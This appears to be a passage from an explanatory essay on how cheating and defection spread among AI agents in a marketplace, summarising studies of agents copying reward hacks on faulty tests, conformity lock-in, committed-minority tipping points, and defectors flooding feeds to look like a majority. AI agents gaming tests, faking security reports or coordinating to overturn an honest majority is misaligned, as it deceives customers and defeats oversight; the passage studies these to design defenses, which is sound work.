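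The same draft gives a reason to think a group can still have influence after it loses its majority. If each superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of sharing human aims and only one survives, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth should be on humanity's side, and that minority can influence the outcome, as small states often influence larger ones by joining coalitions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several AIs would be safer than one, though they warn that people could be casualties of a long conflict between the AIs.

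For example, if two blocs have 45 votes each and a third has ten, any two of them can form a majority, so the small bloc has as much to offer a partner as either large one. It has this influence only while the large blocs disagree, because together they have 90 votes and don't need its ten.

Defectors can hold that position too. If the 70 honest agents split 35 to 35 over next year's fees, neither half can reach 51 votes without votes from the 30 defectors, and the defectors may ask for agent 12's acquittal in return.

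## How defection spreads to honest agents

If the defectors trade their votes on fees to get agent 12 acquitted, agent 12 stays in business and every other seller can see that faking security checks is profitable. Some honest sellers may start doing the same. Four converts among the 70 honest agents would bring the defectors to 34, past the Byzantine limit of 33, and 21 converts would give them a majority.

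The thresholds don't rule out honest agents becoming defectors. These agents judge correctly and behave well at first, unlike those that share a mistake from the beginning. A designer who expects some of them to switch has to count those agents as defectors from the start, which requires a limit on how many will switch. Whether such a limit exists depends on how agents respond to what they see others do.

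### What one accepted cheat does

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking is getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid preregistered every experiment, fixing its design and predictions in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by breaking the rules to pass that test.

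Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, which a program had marked as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

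| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these tests. All 84 times it saw that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. Seeing a cheat accepted therefore doesn't always lead an honest agent to cheat, though this was the only Anthropic model that Vaid tested.

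Some agents also cheated without any example to follow. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents in teams that had an empty file and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. A marketplace that announced it pays for any security report with a complete log would send much the same message.

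### Why rejecting the cheat isn't enough

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agents saw those cheats in the file, nearly all marked as rejected, and 34% of the agents still cheated. Punishment also had a limited effect. The share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68% when the file included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised it.

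If 34% of the 70 honest agents in the marketplace copied agent 12 after its conviction, 24 more agents would defect, bringing the total to 54 defectors out of 100 agents. The real percentage could be far lower, since it depends on the model and the task. But honest agents could still lose their majority after a correct verdict if agent 12's fake reports stay visible.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. One is that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. Many cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, and changing only the label changed how many cheated. The other is that agents learned a method from the file. Every correct solution had failed the faulty test, so a cheat was the only working example they could find, whatever its label. Both probably contribute, because the label had a large effect but many agents also copied rejected cheats.

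If the second explanation matters, the market should take fake reports off display instead of just marking them as fake. Vaid suggests testing this. Hiding the reports would be awkward for a market that relies on public evidence to convict. The market could publish the verdict with a fingerprint of the report and show the report itself only to the jurors, but then the jurors would learn how to fake a check.

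Cheating also carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents moved on to a second problem with an empty file in the same conversation, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were much closer, at 39% and 32%. Restarting agents between jobs may therefore remove much of the tendency to cheat that they have picked up, but it would also discard any useful experience that wasn't in the notes.

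### When copying grows and when it dies out

Vaid's tasks gave honesty a severe handicap, because no honest agent could pass. A marketplace seller can usually do a real security check and get paid for it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out why this matters. In their model, each agent looks at k accepted pieces of earlier work before producing its own. While cheats are rare, each round multiplies their share of the accepted work by about

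R = kθ / u

where θ is the chance that an agent cheats successfully after seeing exactly one cheat among the k examples, and u is the chance that it succeeds when it has seen none. Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

Suppose every seller studies five accepted reports, and one fake among the five leads it to fake its own report 10% of the time. If the market accepts 80% of the reports by sellers that have seen no fakes, R is 5 × 0.1 / 0.8, or about 0.63, and the fakes die out. If the checks are so difficult that the market accepts only 30%, R is about 1.67, and the fakes multiply. The sellers are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but in the second they have far fewer good reports to study alongside the fakes.

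A reviewer can push R below 1, provided it doesn't reject too much honest work. If it rejects half of the fakes and 10% of the good reports, R falls from 1.67 to 0.93. If it rejects half of the fakes and half of the good reports, R stays at 1.67, because the mix that sellers see hasn't changed.

Hu and colleagues found results consistent with this. They trained two small models in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks, then passed the models' work along chains of ordinary agents. Over the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheating ones. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheating agent had left, and in one model it grew, while the comments defending it became more persuasive. In a separate test, an agent combined the work of one cheating agent and three ordinary agents. Almost no cheating solutions survived when at least one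 ordinary agent's solution had also passed.

The two studies found opposite results for Claude and OpenAI models. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheats up to 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 less than 1%, whereas in Vaid's tests the OpenAI models copied and the Claude model didn't. The studies used different model versions and different kinds of cheat. GPT-5.5 also cheated more when its first attempt had failed and it could try again, in 4% to 30% of cases depending on whose work it had seen. A market that screens models with a single test could easily admit some that cheat under other conditions.

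Similarly, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that agents often continued a prohibited course of action handed to them, even though they rarely started one themselves.

### What an honest warning can do

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. In some networks the planted honest agents stayed silent, and in others they posted warnings that the test was faulty.

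Where they stayed silent, 30% of the agents were cheating three rounds after the first effects appeared, compared with 12% where they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Not all of this came from copying. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from 0% to 14%, even with no cheat in view. A planted cheat also doesn't always spread. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

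The timing of a warning in the team chat made a large difference. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when the file had already marked it as accepted. A second warning also helped. With one unlabelled cheat among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one and 2 after two. A note in the file above an honest agent's code had almost no effect, so a warning has to appear where agents will notice it.

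In the marketplace, agent 40 should therefore be able to warn other sellers before agent 12's payment clears, not just file a complaint afterwards. Warnings also avoid much of the free-rider problem that weakens boycotts, because sending a message takes almost no effort. But defectors can send messages too. In Vaid's tests, an endorsement from the cheat itself made no difference, but none of the experiments had cheats post false warnings about honest work.

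Agents can also be warned before any of them defects. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread because the agents that adopt them urge others to adopt them too. Their examples ranged from a devotion to whales to support for AI dominance over people. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune to such ideas. Harmful ideas spread less readily than harmless ones, and ideas spread less when the first agent to hold them could reach only one other agent. But an agent warned about strange ideas may still copy a teammate's shortcut, because the shortcut looks like ordinary work.

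### How a group locks into a position

An agent that copies a cheat gets a passing score, but agents also follow one another when they gain nothing by it. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents a choice between two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. One agent at a time saw what all the others supported and stated its own choice. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no reward for agreeing.

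Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one rule described nearly all the choices. Let m be the share of the group that supports opinion A minus the share that supports B. The chance that an agent chooses A is then

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The conformity term β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and at zero they choose at random. The bias term h measures how far the model itself leans towards A, or towards B if h is negative.

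Suppose opinion A is that sellers must do their security checks, and B is that they may fake them. The agents follow the majority fairly closely (β = 2) and lean slightly towards honesty (h = 0.1). If the others are evenly divided, an agent chooses honesty 60% of the time. If 70% of them support faking, it chooses honesty only 23% of the time. Each agent that gives in makes the majority for faking larger, so the next agent is more likely to give in. A group that starts with more than about 60% support for faking tends to end up near 97%, even though its members lean slightly towards honesty.

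A group can lock in like this only if β is above 1 and the bias is weaker than

√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β)) / β

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27. A group with a stronger bias towards honesty eventually returns to it from any starting point.

The opinions De Marzo and colleagues tested fell on both sides of this limit. Groups running Google's Gemma 3 27B always returned to renewable energy, however many agents started out favouring fossil fuels. When the same model's agents started evenly split on whether to classify people by self-identified gender or biological sex, they always settled on self-identified gender. But when 90% started out favouring biological sex, virtually every run stayed with it. More than 60% of the opinion pairs could lock in for this model, and about 30% could for the version of GPT-5 tested. More capable models tended to follow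 the majority more closely, so better models may not solve the problem.

### How many stubborn agents it takes

A group that has settled on honesty can switch to faking if enough agents push for faking and never change their minds. De Marzo and colleagues derived a formula that gives the number required from β and h. The table applies their formula to the 70 honest agents, assuming nearly all of them support real checks at the start.

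| Conformity (β) | Bias towards honesty (h) | Stubborn defectors needed to tip the 70 | Stubborn honest agents needed to win them back after the defectors leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | About 20 | About 8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | About 30 | About 16 |
| 2 | 0.3 | About 38 | None |

With the settings in the first row, the 30 defectors would win over nearly all of the 70 honest agents, and about 68 of the 70 would go on supporting fake checks even after the defectors were removed. With stronger conformity, the defectors would be right at the threshold for success. Conformity reinforces whichever position a group already holds, so it makes the honest group harder to win over but also harder to win back. A strong bias towards honesty is better, because it raises the number of defectors needed to win the group over and lets the group recover without help.

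These are calculations from a rule about stated opinions, with settings chosen for illustration. Nobody has measured β and h for faking security checks, and an agent may say faking is fine without doing it.

The size of a dangerous minority also varied widely in the experiments. In the main example of a group that changed its view permanently, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones, making up 41% of the total. In other cases, fewer than 10% were enough. Yet when 225 stubborn agents pressed a group of 50 to give up its support for renewable energy, the group returned to its old view after they left.

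Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found an even wider range in a game where agents do gain by agreeing. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two letters. Both win 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember only their last few rounds. Groups settled on a common letter without a leader. The researchers then started groups that already agreed on a letter and added agents committed to the other. Groups generally settled more easily on one of the two letters, which is labeled the strong letter in the table.

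| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn the strong letter | Needed to overturn the weak letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means the group abandoned the letter on its own. Experiments with people in similar games have found a threshold of about 25%, and estimates from theoretical models range from 10% to 40%. A committed minority of 30% would have succeeded in five of the eight cases in the table.

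The choice of conventions matters as much as the model. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the critical share of committed defectors for many pairs of words. In groups running a DeepSeek model, 3% was enough to replace one word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. In large groups the critical share settled at a fixed value, so a bigger market would need more committed defectors but not a larger proportion of them. They also found that a group that resists a direct push towards one convention may still reach it in stages.

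Testing agents individually won't reveal which option a group will favor. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that groups sometimes settled on the word their members had individually liked less. Small groups could settle on either word, while larger ones settled more predictably on one.

However, the letters in these games are equally good choices, unlike honesty and fraud. Agent 12 earns its extra $100 a month whether or not anyone else fakes checks, so a seller tempted by the money has a reason to join even if few others have. But developers also train models not to deceive customers, while nobody trains them to prefer a particular letter. The letter games therefore show that committed minorities can overturn a settled convention, but not how many defectors it would take to overturn honesty in a marketplace.

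### Which side conformity helps

Agents respond to seeing others punished as well as to seeing them succeed. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as purchasing assistants for a company. An environmental rule called for certified suppliers on large purchases, but these charged at least $5,200, while others charged as little as $2,800. When the instructions described the rule neutrally and mentioned a small, unlikely fine, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8% of the time. When it also read that another company had been fined, the figure was 92%. Gemini 3 Flash went from 12% to 80%. News that another company had escaped an audit had the opposite effect, though the drop was statistically clear in only two models, at 28 and 41 percentage points.

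The news of a fine worked much better here than the audit notice did in Vaid's experiment. One likely reason is that Vaid's agents read about the penalty next to a working cheat, while the purchasing assistants had no method to learn, since anyone can pick a cheaper supplier. If so, the marketplace should tell everyone that agent 12 lost its deposit, but not how it faked the logs.

A majority should also be careful about advertising small fines. When the rule was a plain command with no penalty, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. After Okamoto and colleagues added an unlikely fine of $2,400, it complied only 34% of the time, apparently because it treated the fine as a price to weigh against the savings. It always complied when the fine was large and likely.

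Conformity therefore helps the honest majority as long as most of the work agents see is honest, agents can earn enough by doing real checks, and sellers hear about penalties and get warnings early. Defectors gain the advantage when honest work keeps failing, accepted fakes stay visible, or agents only weakly prefer honesty.

What agents see may also differ from what most agents do. De Marzo and colleagues point out that an agent follows the majority it observes, so a minority that posts more than its share can look like a majority. If each of the 30 defectors posts three messages defending fake checks for every one from an honest agent, defectors will write 90 of every 160 messages. Extra accounts can add to the effect even if the market gives them no vote. The market could counter this by showing each seller a random sample of verified jobs, with one job from each owner, instead of a feed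 that favours whoever posts most.
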